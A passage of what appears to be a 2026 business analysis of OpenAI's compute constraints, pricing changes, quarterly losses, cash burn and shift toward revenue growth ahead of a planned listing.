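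Other products needed the same chips. OpenAI changed its pricing tiers at its developer day on 29 September. In *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, a Semafor analysis, Albergotti (2026) considered this change more revealing than dots, the new tool that got most of the attention. Albergotti was concerned about the cost of offering always-on assistants, which can keep using chips while their owners sleep. If an owner pays a flat fee, OpenAI earns nothing from the additional work.

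OpenAI said in July that demand was growing faster than capacity, yet in September it launched GPT-6 Luna at half the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna. The lower price would have been an odd choice if Luna was displacing more profitable work, unless the new model needs much less computing or OpenAI expected more chips soon. If OpenAI had planned its capacity for the revenue it hoped to have by November, some of that capacity may now be free for low-priced work.

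### Losses before a stock market listing

Analysts warned in July that lower prices could strain OpenAI's finances before it sold shares to the public. Concern about its computing bills predated the Luna cut. In April, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed monthly revenue targets and that Friar had told colleagues it might be unable to pay for future computing contracts if revenue didn't grow fast enough (Inshorts, *Won't have money for contracts if we don't grow faster*). The company planned to spend as much as $600 billion on computing by 2030 (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is ‘strongly positioned,’ says Wedbush’s Dan Ives*).

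Friar disputed this pessimistic view, saying OpenAI was "beating our plan at the highest level" and saw "a vertical wall of demand", but she did not claim OpenAI had met every target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026).

In the third quarter, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Those figures exclude share-based pay, which 龙 puts at another $2.6 billion for the quarter. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and adjusted costs by about $4.1 billion, so OpenAI spent an extra $1.24 for every extra dollar it took in. Much of the extra spending may have gone on research and training new models, so it doesn't show that Luna loses money.

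Flat revenue makes the warning more serious, because OpenAI's computing contracts commit it to the same spending even if sales are lower than expected. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, more than it had planned, and has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. A source told her that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that can be spent, it would last almost three years at this year's rate, or less if computing bills keep growing. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027.

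On the day of the Journal's December report, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that revenue was now the company's main goal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes this as a shift in focus from adding users to short-term revenue. Brockman said OpenAI would keep its free and cheap tiers but would sometimes build first for customers "who can pay for a new capability" (quoted in Neely, *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)*, 2026).
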